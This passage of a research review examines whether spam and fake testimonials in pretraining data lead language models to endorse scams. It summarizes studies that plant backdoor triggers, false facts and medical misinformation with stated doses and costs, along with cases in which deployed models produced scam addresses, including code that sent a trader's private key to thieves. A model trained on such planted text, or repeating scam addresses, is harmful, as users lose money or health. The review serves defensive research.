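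*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, found more lasting effects. The researchers trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them planted. The planted text consisted of chats about 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, and in the factual chats the assistant always gave the wrong answer. After instruction tuning and a further round of training on preferred answers, the models still favored the planted side more often than clean models did. One tuned model with 7 billion weights said that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave invented areas for both.

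The effect lasted in Zhang, Rando and colleagues' 2024 study but mostly faded in Graf and colleagues' study. The 2024 study planted 40 differently worded questions for each comparison, which may have taught its models a more general preference. The two groups may also have tuned their models on different examples. Neither paper tests these explanations. The amount of planted text doesn't explain the difference. If the 2024 study divided its text evenly among the 100 comparisons, each got about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the total, which is the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues used. Model size doesn't explain it either, because the smallest model in the 2024 study was smaller than the two in which Graf and colleagues saw the least effect after tuning.

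### How many comments is 0.001%?

The largest model in the brand experiment trained on 52 billion tokens, so the lowest planting rate comes to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. If these were all copies of the 20 texts for one pair of brands, each text would appear about 500 times. The Tavoquin testimonial is longer, perhaps 150 tokens, so about 3,500 copies would add up to 520,000 tokens.

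If 4% of comments survive filtering, 10,000 comments in the corpus correspond to about 250,000 on the web. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of them would make up about 3 million short comments, corresponding to 75 million before filtering. The numbers on the web could be lower, because a comment that stays online for years can enter the corpus from several crawls.

This arithmetic assumes that the effect depends on the comments' share of the training text, which may be wrong. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of different sizes.

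All the comment spam in a corpus could well exceed 0.001% of its text. If 1% of the text on Wettig and colleagues' comment pages were spam, for example, it would make up 0.08% of their corpus. But this spam promotes many different healers, lenders and hackers, and some spammers change the name in every copy. The copies still share the claim that a herbal medicine cured someone's herpes, so a model is more likely to pick up that claim than the name Tavoquin.

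### From car brands to miracle cures

None of the planted text in either study was fraudulent testimony, and the brand results could overstate or understate the effect of fake testimonials. A clean model was almost evenly split between Citroën and Renault, so a small shift was enough to change its answer. It would start far from evenly split on whether herpes can be cured, because a great many health pages say there is no cure. The false answer about Texas suggests that planted text can sometimes outweigh a well-documented fact, but that took thousands of chats written for the purpose.

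By contrast, if a user asks about an unknown healer such as Dr. Tavoquin by name, the corpus may contain nothing about him except testimonials, so no other text would counter even a few copies. Neither experiment tested whether a model would learn anything from so few.

Testimonials also differ in form from the planted brand texts, which pose a question and answer it, much as the test does, whereas a testimonial tells a story and ends with a phone number. For a testimonial to affect the model's advice, the model would have to generalize from Marta Quillby's story to a stranger's question about treatment, which is a bigger step than repeating that Citroën is more comfortable.

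### Mass-produced articles

Propagandists also produce enough text that it could affect training data, and researchers have looked for some of it in Common Crawl. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media and Telegram posts in bulk. In *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, Nelly P. (2026) reports for the investigative group CheckFirst that the network had published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages by November 2026.

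*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 study by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found that Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Even if all 40,000 had been in one crawl the size of December's, they would have made up only 0.002% of its pages. The pages cover many subjects, so any one false claim would have a much smaller share.

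DFRLab counted pages in the archive before any developer had filtered them, so its number isn't comparable with the share of comments that survive Dolma 3's filters. It expects the articles to distort future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. It could not test this because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open base model from Meta, has training data that ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

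The lab did test older material by giving the model the start of a text and checking whether it continued word for word. The results varied widely:

- The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian operation, although the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages.
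- It also reproduced nothing from the Chinese-linked news sites known as Glassbridge. Their articles load only when a browser runs the page's code, so the archived pages that the lab checked were empty.
- It did reproduce press releases that the same network had circulated. Given a company's name, it could supply the phone number and web address from the company's announcement.

A text's presence in the archive is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can repeat it. The RT article may also have appeared on other sites, which would have given the model more copies to learn from.

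The press releases are closest to the testimonials because they show that a model can learn contact details from promotional text. The companies in them may have been honest, but the fraudulent press releases the CFTC warns about could plausibly enter a corpus in the same way. DFRLab does not say how many phone numbers it tried, so its result shows that models do reproduce such details but not how often.

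The evidence is stronger for Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. They found matches in 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%. CulturaX is already filtered, so this text had survived cleaning.

The researchers then continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable to the government than the original model's. That number of documents is similar to the 10,000 comments above, but the conditions are not comparable because the model was trained on whole articles in a concentrated block at the end of its training, while comments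 would be scattered among billions of tokens of other text.

Developers can remove much of the Pravda material because it appears on sites they can list. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual open model, describes excluding the network's domains along with others under European Union sanctions. A list of domains is much less useful against spam comments on ordinary sites.

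## What do models learn from the spam that remains?

Pretraining teaches a model to predict spam in the places where spam usually appears. A model can become very good at this without recommending a scam to anyone. For each token in the corpus, the training program calculates a loss from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

*loss = −ln p(next token | preceding text)*

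The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Suppose that 90% of the texts that open like the Tavoquin testimonial, with a name, a country and a herpes diagnosis, go on to praise a healer. A model that gives this continuation a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 at that point, while one that gives it a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 2.08. Training therefore pushes the probability toward 0.9, even though medical pages agree that no healer can cure herpes.

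By the same rule, a base model rarely mentions healers when it continues most other kinds of text. If only one in 1,000 pages that open with a doctor's explanation of herpes goes on to praise a healer, the model predicts best by giving that continuation a probability of 0.001. The same model can therefore reproduce a healer's name and phone number when it continues a testimonial and give standard medical advice when it continues a clinic's page.

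Instruction tuning probably includes few example answers that resemble comment spam, so a model should answer a plain question about herpes mostly from what it learned from medical pages. It is more likely to endorse the spam's claims if the question is worded like spam, or if the corpus has so much false text on a subject that it affects answers to plain questions too.

Models can be much more likely to support a false claim when the question assumes it is true. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) put 12 disputed medical claims to four general instruction-tuned models. When they asked whether there was any evidence that chelation therapy, a treatment that removes metals from the body, treats cancer, all four models correctly answered that no reliable data supports this. When they asked *how* it treats cancer, one model, Flan-T5, answered that chelation is used for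 cancer. Over all 12 claims, the models supported the false claim in 10% of their answers to direct questions and 31% of their answers to leading ones. This may be because a leading question looks more like the start of a page that promotes the treatment, or because the models tend to accept what a user assumes.

### Copies and memorization

A model is more likely to memorize a text that appears many times in its training corpus. According to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text, earlier researchers found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much memorization as going from 1 to 10. Lee and colleagues cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold by removing repeated passages.

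*Merlin* cites a finding that a near-copy contributes about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. If that holds for testimonials, 500 versions with different healers' names would teach a model the shared story about as well as 400 identical copies.

A model may not reproduce a text even when its training data contains many copies. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, notes that models generate repeated passages much less often than they would if they had memorized them perfectly. Larger models memorize more, and *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that they need fewer repetitions to do so.

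In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) controlled how many copies of certain texts appeared in the training data. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts up to 256 times each into filtered web text, then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of it. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt gave the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

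At the survival rate that Graf and colleagues measured, a spammer could get 16 copies into a corpus by posting about 400 comments. But 16 copies had a weaker effect in the 500-billion-token corpus, and FineWeb is 30 times larger than that. If only the proportion of copies mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 in FineWeb, or about 60,000 comments before filtering. However, developers would probably train a larger model on that much text, and a larger model would need fewer copies.

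Memorization also depends on when the texts appear in training. Wei and colleagues found that the finished model had not memorized the texts if they were inserted only during the first quarter of training. It memorized more when the texts were inserted only during the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. A model may therefore forget a testimonial that appears once, early in training, while one with thousands of copies keeps appearing until the end.

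The researchers also trained models on biographies that GPT-4.1-mini had reworded without changing the facts. These models could still supply the facts. With many copies, the larger one recalled them better from a name alone than the model trained on identical copies. A spammer who rewrites the story for every site but keeps the healer's name might therefore teach a model more about him than one who pastes the same text everywhere. The model might still not learn how to reach him, because the models in the study memorized some kinds of detail, including email addresses, differently from others.

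Memorizing a text does not guarantee that a model can use it in another form. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common sense, into training data, either as sentences with the blank filled in or as multiple-choice questions. When they tested a model in the other format, it did worse on these questions than on questions it had never seen. A model could likewise memorize Marta Quillby's story without becoming more likely to recommend her healer when a user asks about treatment.

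### How much false text does it take?

Three groups of researchers have planted small amounts of harmful text in pretraining data and measured its effects. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted triggers, brand preferences and false facts. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025) planted medical misinformation.

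| Study | Planted text | Smallest dose with a clear effect | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 250 documents (0.00016% of the largest model's tokens) | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | A trigger phrase followed by gibberish | 0.001% of tokens | Effect remained |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chats that favor a brand or a false fact | 0.1% of tokens, the only dose tested | Effect remained |
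| Alber and colleagues | False medical articles | 0.001% of training data | Effect remained |

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on up to 260 billion tokens. Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. With 250 such documents in the corpus, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models did not need more planted documents than the smallest, even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

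The trigger phrase occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model a different continuation, and the model can learn to write gibberish after it without changing its other predictions. A herbal cure for herpes contradicts many health pages, so this result does not show that 250 testimonials would teach a model that such a cure works. Dr. Tavoquin's name is more like a trigger, since almost nobody else uses it. A few hundred copies could plausibly teach a model to follow his name with praise, but this would mainly affect people who already know the name and ask about him.

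Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus dilutes planted text, whereas Souly and colleagues found that corpus size hardly matters. One reason may be that Souly and colleagues mostly increased the model and the corpus together, and larger models need fewer examples to learn. But they also trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, with similar results, so this can't be the whole explanation. What the model has to learn probably matters too, since all 250 documents teach one simple rule, while each biography contains its own facts.

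Zhang and colleagues' figure of 0.001% is also for a trigger that produces gibberish. They tested their chats about products and facts only at a hundred times that dose. They also planted a trigger meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, but it had no measurable effect on safety after instruction tuning. The dose needed for gibberish is therefore a poor guide to the dose needed for anything more complicated.

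Alber and colleagues' experiment is the closest to health fraud. According to a report by the technology site TechSpot, they chose 60 medical topics, had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation about them, and replaced a small part of the Pile's text on those topics with it. They then trained models on the altered corpora, gradually reducing the amount of misinformation. When it made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives a different figure for the same proportion, a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them.

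Small models make plenty of medical mistakes anyway, so the 7% is hard to interpret without a clean model's error rate. The increase over that rate is more useful. NYU Langone, the hospital where the researchers work, confirms that the most popular open benchmarks for medical models did not detect the altered ones. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning did not repair them.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the lowest dose for a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100 to generate. The articles would total about 20 million tokens, the length of roughly 133,000 copies of the Tavoquin testimonial. All the health testimonials on the web might add up to that much. But GPT-3.5 wrote the articles to be persuasive, and they probably resemble an answer in form more than a patient's story does.

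### False claims that nobody planted

Jia and colleagues studied false claims that were already in open corpora, which is closer to the situation with ordinary spam. For each of 12 claims, they searched for documents that mentioned both parts of the claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism," and had GPT-4o judge whether a sample of these documents supported or opposed it. They used these judgments to estimate how many documents supported the claim, and what share these were of all the documents that either supported or opposed it.

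The share of documents supporting a claim mattered more than their number. The version of Dolma the researchers searched had about 330 documents supporting the claim that vaccines contain microchips and about 330 supporting the claim that magnets relieve arthritis. Nearly all the other documents on the microchip claim debunked it, so the supporting ones were only 4% of those that took a side. For the magnet claim, the figure was 66%. OLMo, a model trained on Dolma, denied the microchip claim when the researchers asked about it directly, but did not deny the magnet claim.

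Alpaca, whose base model trained on a different corpus, gave the same pattern of answers. The magnet claim did better than the microchip claim, although its corpus had 83 documents supporting the magnet claim and about 390 supporting the microchip claim. Twelve claims are too few to establish a general rule, and people may write more rebuttals of claims that are easier to refute. But the results fit what next-token training should produce, since documents that contradict a claim also affect the model's predictions.

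Just 40 pages could give Dr. Tavoquin a share of support close to 100%, unless somebody has published a warning about him. This may be the greatest risk from testimonials, because few people bother to debunk an obscure healer, and a spammer can invent a new name as soon as someone debunks the old one.

Personal stories can add to the support for a claim. Jia and colleagues also examined the true statement that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective at preventing measles. Of the Dolma documents that took a side, 17% opposed it, and their opposition came from anecdotal accounts. Most of the support for the disputed claims came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, which could plausibly contain testimonials too. The researchers did not check whether any of the pages were fraudulent.

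### Learning which sources to trust

A model could also learn to take in less from unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023). They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases.

The training text included definitions, which linked an alias to a name, and questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used as a reliable tag and the other as an unreliable tag. If a definition with the reliable tag identified *xyz* as Cleopatra, the answers were consistent with it, for instance giving the occupation of *xyz* as queen. Definitions with the unreliable tag always conflicted with the answers.

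In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, some with each tag, but no questions, and then asked it about the new aliases. The model's answers agreed more often with the definitions that had the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were true. The model had apparently learned in the first stage to take in more from text with that tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and stronger in larger models.

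The model still learned some of the unreliable definitions. In a more direct test that asked for the name behind an alias, a completely new tag worked even better than the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. Because the experiment used fine-tuning on artificial text, it shows that a model can learn to favor a source but doesn't measure how much this protects it from web spam.

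*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that junk text can also reduce how much knowledge a model stores. In its experiments, junk made up seven-eighths of the training text and useful facts made up the rest. The model still processed each useful fact 100 times, so adding the junk made training eight times longer. When the junk resembled random facts, the model stored much less knowledge per weight. Adding a special marker to the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss. With the marker and 300 repetitions of each fact, the model stored about as much as it would with 100 repetitions and no junk.

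Junk made up 87.5% of this training text, while spam and advertising pages made up 2.2% of Wettig and colleagues' corpus. The junk was also random, whereas testimonials repeat the same few stories, which take little capacity to learn. The experiment suggests that source labels can help a model use its capacity well, but ordinary amounts of spam probably do much less harm than the junk did.

Real pages already have a label of this kind, their web address, but pretraining often leaves it out. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes putting the address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The model reads the address but does not have to predict it. The last 10% of training leaves the addresses out, because a model trained with them throughout performs worse without them.

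In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the average benchmark score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality, topic or format gave no noticeable benefit, though results for such labels are mixed. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, such labels can make a model worse at identifying the kind of text from a short passage. That could be a disadvantage with spam, since a model without live web search often has only the user's question to work from. None of these papers tested whether training with addresses makes a model less likely to treat a fraudulent claim as true or repeat it.

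An address should help most with sites that publish only spam. If every page on a free blog is a testimonial, a model can learn to expect testimonials from that blog and nowhere else. But when the Tavoquin testimonial is in the comments on a library's site, it has the same address as the librarian's article. If 98% of the library's text is reliable and 2% is comment spam, the address is still a good sign of reliable text, but it applies equally to the spam.

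Comment spam also makes a site's address less informative. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made their tags match the truth less consistently, the difference between the two sources shrank. A few testimonials would hardly change how informative a library's address is, but thousands of them on a neglected site could make its address mostly uninformative.

The model can still use clues in the text, such as a commenter's name and date, an abrupt change of subject, or a WhatsApp number. These clues may work better than the web address because they distinguish the comment from the article. But text extraction and rewriting can remove some of them.

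### Does spam make a model less honest?

A model trained on lies might become less honest even about subjects the lies don't cover. There is little evidence that spam has this effect. The closest large experiment, reported in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025), used Twitter posts. The researchers continued pretraining four instruction-tuned models on either junk or control posts, then instruction-tuned them again.

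They defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition covered any post of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, and its control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. The content definition covered any post that GPT-4o-mini classified as superficial or sensational, such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and exaggerated claims. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini's classifications 76% of the time.

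The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The reasoning score is the model's accuracy on difficult school science questions when it explains its steps. The risk score measures how readily it follows harmful instructions, so a higher score is worse.

| Share of junk | Reasoning, junk by engagement | Risk, junk by engagement | Reasoning, junk by content | Risk, junk by content |
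|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Twitter training | 77.2 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 89.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 88.8 | 67.7 | 84.4 |

Training only on short, popular posts lowered the reasoning score by about 15 points compared with training on the control posts. The model often answered without reasoning first. More instruction tuning helped, but even with ten times as many examples, the score stayed about 17 points below the original model's.

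Sensational posts resemble spam more than popular posts do, but they did less damage. The reasoning score did not fall even when half of the posts were sensational. The risk score was 83.8 after training on tweets with no junk and only 0.6 points higher after training on junk alone, so most of the increase came from training on tweets of any kind.

Length seems to explain much of the rest. Posts selected only for being short raised the risk score from 61.2 to 89.8, while posts selected only for popularity raised it from 64.8 to 71.2. The Tavoquin testimonial has around 150 tokens and presumably no likes, so it would count as a control post under the engagement definition.

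With 20% junk, neither score differed much from the control, whichever definition the researchers used. Filtered web corpora probably have much less spam than that, and it is spread throughout pretraining rather than concentrated at the end. The main tests covered reasoning, long documents, harmful requests and personality questionnaires. None of these measures honesty, and a model that follows harmful instructions more readily does not necessarily lie more.

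There is somewhat better evidence that training on bad advice about one subject can worsen a model's answers on others. According to TechSpot, Alber and colleagues' altered models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects that the planted articles did not cover. This effect was still within medicine, though, and the planted articles were written to mislead.

The blog post *I'm worried about adversarial training data* describes a cruder example of bad advice spreading to other questions. Its author fine-tuned GPT-2, a very small and old model, on 51,760 ordinary question-and-answer pairs plus 100 copies of an added pair. The added question was how to hack a neighbor's wifi, and the answer recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The fine-tuned model recommended the app for hacking, but also for robbing a store and getting a flight to New York.

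With ten copies, the model did not recommend the app consistently. The 100 copies had a much better chance of influencing the model than a testimonial in a pretraining corpus would, because they made up about 0.2% of the fine-tuning examples and were already written as a user's question and an assistant's answer.

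## Do deployed models send people to scams?

In November 2024, a cryptocurrency trader asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token and lost about $2,500 to a scam address in the code it wrote. Chen and colleagues reconstruct the case from the chat history he published. ChatGPT first wrote a script for Ethereum, the wrong blockchain. When he corrected it to Solana, it wrote a harmless script that used a genuine programming library. He then asked for the script to buy on the trading platform pump.fun, and the next version sent his wallet's private key to the scam address.

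A private key is a secret number that gives control of everything in a wallet. A legitimate trading service never asks for it, because the user's computer signs each transaction and sends only the signature. The script also had errors, so the trader spent several more rounds fixing it with ChatGPT before it ran. The thieves emptied the wallet within 30 minutes. He said he had been in a hurry and had used his main wallet, according to heise online's short news report *ChatGPT*.

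The scam address probably came from a live web search, although Chen and colleagues present the theft as an example of what happens when models absorb such addresses in training. According to an editor's note in CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*, the trader's screenshot shows a "sources" section, which suggests that ChatGPT had searched the web. The article also reports that the scam domain was only two months old. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the training cutoff of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, so the address is very unlikely to have been in its pretraining corpus.

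*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, reports that at least five other programmers copied the same thieves' code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools.

### Coding requests that lead to scam addresses

Chen and colleagues built Scam2Prompt to test whether models also produce scam addresses without searching the web. It works in four steps:

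1. The researchers took about 307,000 addresses from two public blocklists of scam sites. Many of the sites were gone, but 28,570 pages still had readable text.
2. They gave the pages to three language models, which wrote 265,114 coding requests that a programmer might plausibly make.
3. They sent every request to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which wrote more than a million programs.
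4. They extracted the web addresses from each program and ran them through three detectors: ChainPatrol, Google Safe Browsing and SecLookup. A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged any address in it.

On average, 4.24% of the programs contained a malicious address. The rate ranged from 3.19% to 5.94%, depending on which model wrote the requests and which wrote the code. Adding more randomness to the models' output made little difference.

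Only 2.8% of the requests accounted for 57% of the malicious programs. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 of these requests, and three of the four did so for the other 4,142.

The researchers aimed their requests at scam pages, so the 4.24% is not the rate that programmers would see in everyday work. Under their instructions, each request had to include several of a scam page's keywords and be "most likely to direct" a language model to that page. If one in 1,000 everyday coding requests resembled these, and the rest never led to a scam, only about one program in 24,000 would contain a malicious address.

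Of the 3,150 requests that all four models failed, 1,991 (63%) mentioned a known scam address. Repeating a scam address from the user's request is a less serious mistake than introducing one the user hadn't mentioned.

The test told the models to return only code, so any warning had to go in the code's comments. In one example, comments in a program by xAI's Grok said that the address was assumed and that the user should check it against the service's documentation. That check would not have helped, because the service was on a scam blocklist.

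### Seven models from 2025

To test newer models, Chen and colleagues made a benchmark from the requests that all four earlier models had failed. They took all 1,159 that named no scam site and a random 400 that did, then removed 182 that were not realistic coding requests. This left 1,377, of which 1,035 named no scam site. About half concern cryptocurrency. The others cover subjects such as online shops, investment and data collection, and 11 are about health.

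The table gives the results for seven models. The last three columns cover only the 1,035 requests that named no scam site, with rates calculated from the paper's counts. "Refused" means the model's content filter blocked the request.

| Model | Malicious, all requests | Malicious, no site named | Refused, no site named | Malicious share of completed programs, no site named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
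| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% (143) | 36.7% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% (213) | 1.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% (370) | 8.0% | 39.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% (452) | 1.3% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% (468) | 0.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% (486) | 0.1% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% (505) | 0.6% | 49.3% |

Leaving out the requests that named a scam site barely changes the rates, and raises them slightly for six of the seven models, so the models were not just copying addresses from the requests. However, a request could apparently name a scam service and still count as naming no scam site. The paper's worked example asks for code for a named Bitcoin mixer, a service that hides where coins came from. The mixer's name is also a flagged web address, but not the address of the scam page that inspired the request.

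Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate mainly because it refused 553 requests, or 40% of the benchmark. The programs it did write were about as likely as GPT-5's to contain a malicious address. The benchmark includes no harmless requests, so it can't be used to measure how many of them a filter this strict would also block.

The table may understate GPT-5's refusals. GPT-5 failed to complete another 126 requests in the full benchmark, mostly because it wrote prose instead of code, and the paper doesn't report how much of that prose was refusals or warnings. GPT-5 was the only one of the seven models to refuse in the Bitcoin mixer example.

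These rates reflect everyday use even less than the 4.24% does, because the benchmark contains only requests that four models had already failed. Chen and colleagues therefore call it a stress test. GPT-4o had failed every request when they were selected, but it failed only 50.0% when the researchers ran the benchmark on it again in November 2025. They suggest that OpenAI may have updated the model. The selection could also explain part of the drop, because a model's output can vary between runs and some of the original failures may have been one-offs.

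### Guardrails, search and address checks

A guardrail is a separate program that screens what users ask and what a model answers. Chen and colleagues tried three on the benchmark requests and on the roughly 3,450 malicious programs that the seven models had written:

- Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard flagged none of the requests and only 8 of the programs, although the researchers had added a category for scam addresses to its instructions.
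- OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 9 requests and none of the programs.
- Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 88 requests and 291 of the programs, or 8.4%.

These tools judge text by its content, and a program that sends payment details to a scam site looks much like one that sends them to a real shop. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) makes a similar point about scam messages, noting that language models have no built-in way to tell which addresses are safe. It therefore looks up each unfamiliar address on ScamAdviser, a site that rates websites, and adds the result to the prompt.

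Telling GPT-4o to check addresses with live search helped more than the guardrails did. Chen and colleagues gave it a search tool and told it to return only a short warning if any address in its code was unsafe. The malicious share fell from 50.0% to 29.4%, and GPT-4o gave the warning for 208 of the 1,377 requests. The experiment added the search tool and the instruction to check together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. In many of the remaining failures, GPT-4o either found nothing about the address and used it anyway, or found pages that didn't clearly identify it as a scam.

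The researchers argue that developers should run every address in a finished program through scam detectors before the user sees the code. To their knowledge, no developer of a major model did this at the time of the study. In their experiments, this check would have caught every malicious program, but only because they used the same detectors to decide which programs were malicious.

Real scams can be too new for the detectors. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google Safe Browsing flags fewer than one in five phishing sites (fake sites that steal passwords or payment details) and takes 4.5 days on average to do so. An address check would still be worthwhile because it takes little computation and could catch many older scams. For new ones, a stricter rule might help, such as a warning whenever code sends a private key anywhere.

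### Asking a model where to log in

Netcraft tested a simpler request in 2025. Its researchers told models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that they had lost a bookmark, or wanted to be sure they had the right site, and asked where to log in to 50 well-known brands. The answers contained 97 different domains:

- 64 (66%) belonged to the right brand;
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked or inactive; and
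- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

None of the 97 domains was an active scam in Netcraft's count, but a scammer could register one of the inactive domains and wait for visitors. These errors also differ from the ones in Scam2Prompt, because a model can invent a plausible address without having seen any spam.

Netcraft's numbers don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, because it counted each domain once, however often the models gave it. If the models had answered 500 questions and each of the 33 wrong domains had come up once, about 7% of the answers would have been wrong. Netcraft also has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells services that find and take down scam sites. It reports that the models did worse on regional banks and credit unions than on global brands, which seems plausible,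 since the training data presumably has less text about the regional institutions.

### Scams that come from live search

Netcraft also gives an example from Perplexity, an AI search engine. When someone asked it for the Wells Fargo login page, its top link was a free Google Sites page that imitated the bank. This was a retrieval failure, meaning the system found a fraudulent page and presented it as a good source.

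*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) comes closest to measuring how often live AI search cites malicious sites in everyday use. The study checked the domains cited by six AI search services with VirusTotal, which combines reports from 97 security vendors, and counted a domain as malicious if at least two vendors flagged it. The malicious share ranged from 0.23% to 0.34% across the AI services, compared with 0.23% for ordinary Google results and 0.42% for Bing. AI search therefore doesn't seem to cite dangerous sites much more or less often than ordinary search does.

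These figures are shares of domains, not of answers, and they leave out scams on legitimate sites. VirusTotal is unlikely to flag a respectable review site where a scammer has posted a false phone number.

In 2025, a customer looking for Royal Caribbean's phone number found a false number of this kind in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1187*. An impostor answered and took his credit card details, and $768 in fraudulent charges followed. ChatGPT reportedly cited the false number too. Scammers post such numbers on review sites and message boards, and Google may pick up a number if enough pages repeat it, according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google's 'AI Overview' Pointed Him to a Customer Service Number*.

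This was also a retrieval failure, at least for ChatGPT. In the Post's article, as reproduced by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said that many of the web pages ChatGPT had referenced for the number seemed to be gone, and that ChatGPT's answers can take time to update after pages are removed. Google said it had acted on several of the false numbers and was working on broader improvements for rare searches. In 2026, Wired again found scam numbers in AI Overviews, according to Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026).

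Fake shops can get into answers in the same way. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* describes a test in which Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the British brand Russell & Bromley. ChatGPT suggested products and prices, and some of its source links led to copies of the retailer's site. Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products* quotes Ask Silver's explanation that the brand had gone into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026 and no longer had an official site. People were still searching for it, so the copies had little competition.

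ChatGPT linked to the fake shops as sources for its search answers, so removing the shops from pretraining data would not have prevented the links. *Poisoned AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, by Britain's National Trading Standards, cites Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a trigger in a model, but that experiment was about pretraining.

Live search can therefore both cause and prevent these failures. It probably supplied the address that emptied the trader's wallet, but it cut GPT-4o's malicious rate by about two-fifths when the researchers told the model to check addresses. Search failures are also easier to fix. A search company can block a page as soon as someone reports it, whereas a model can keep giving out an address it learned in training until the developer changes the model or adds a filter.

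### Advice about casinos and health products

The broadest test of chatbot advice in this area concerns gambling. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes how the news organization Investigate Europe tested seven chatbots in ten European countries over two weeks. The chatbots recommended casinos without a European license in three-quarters of their replies, sometimes with praise such as "secure and fast."

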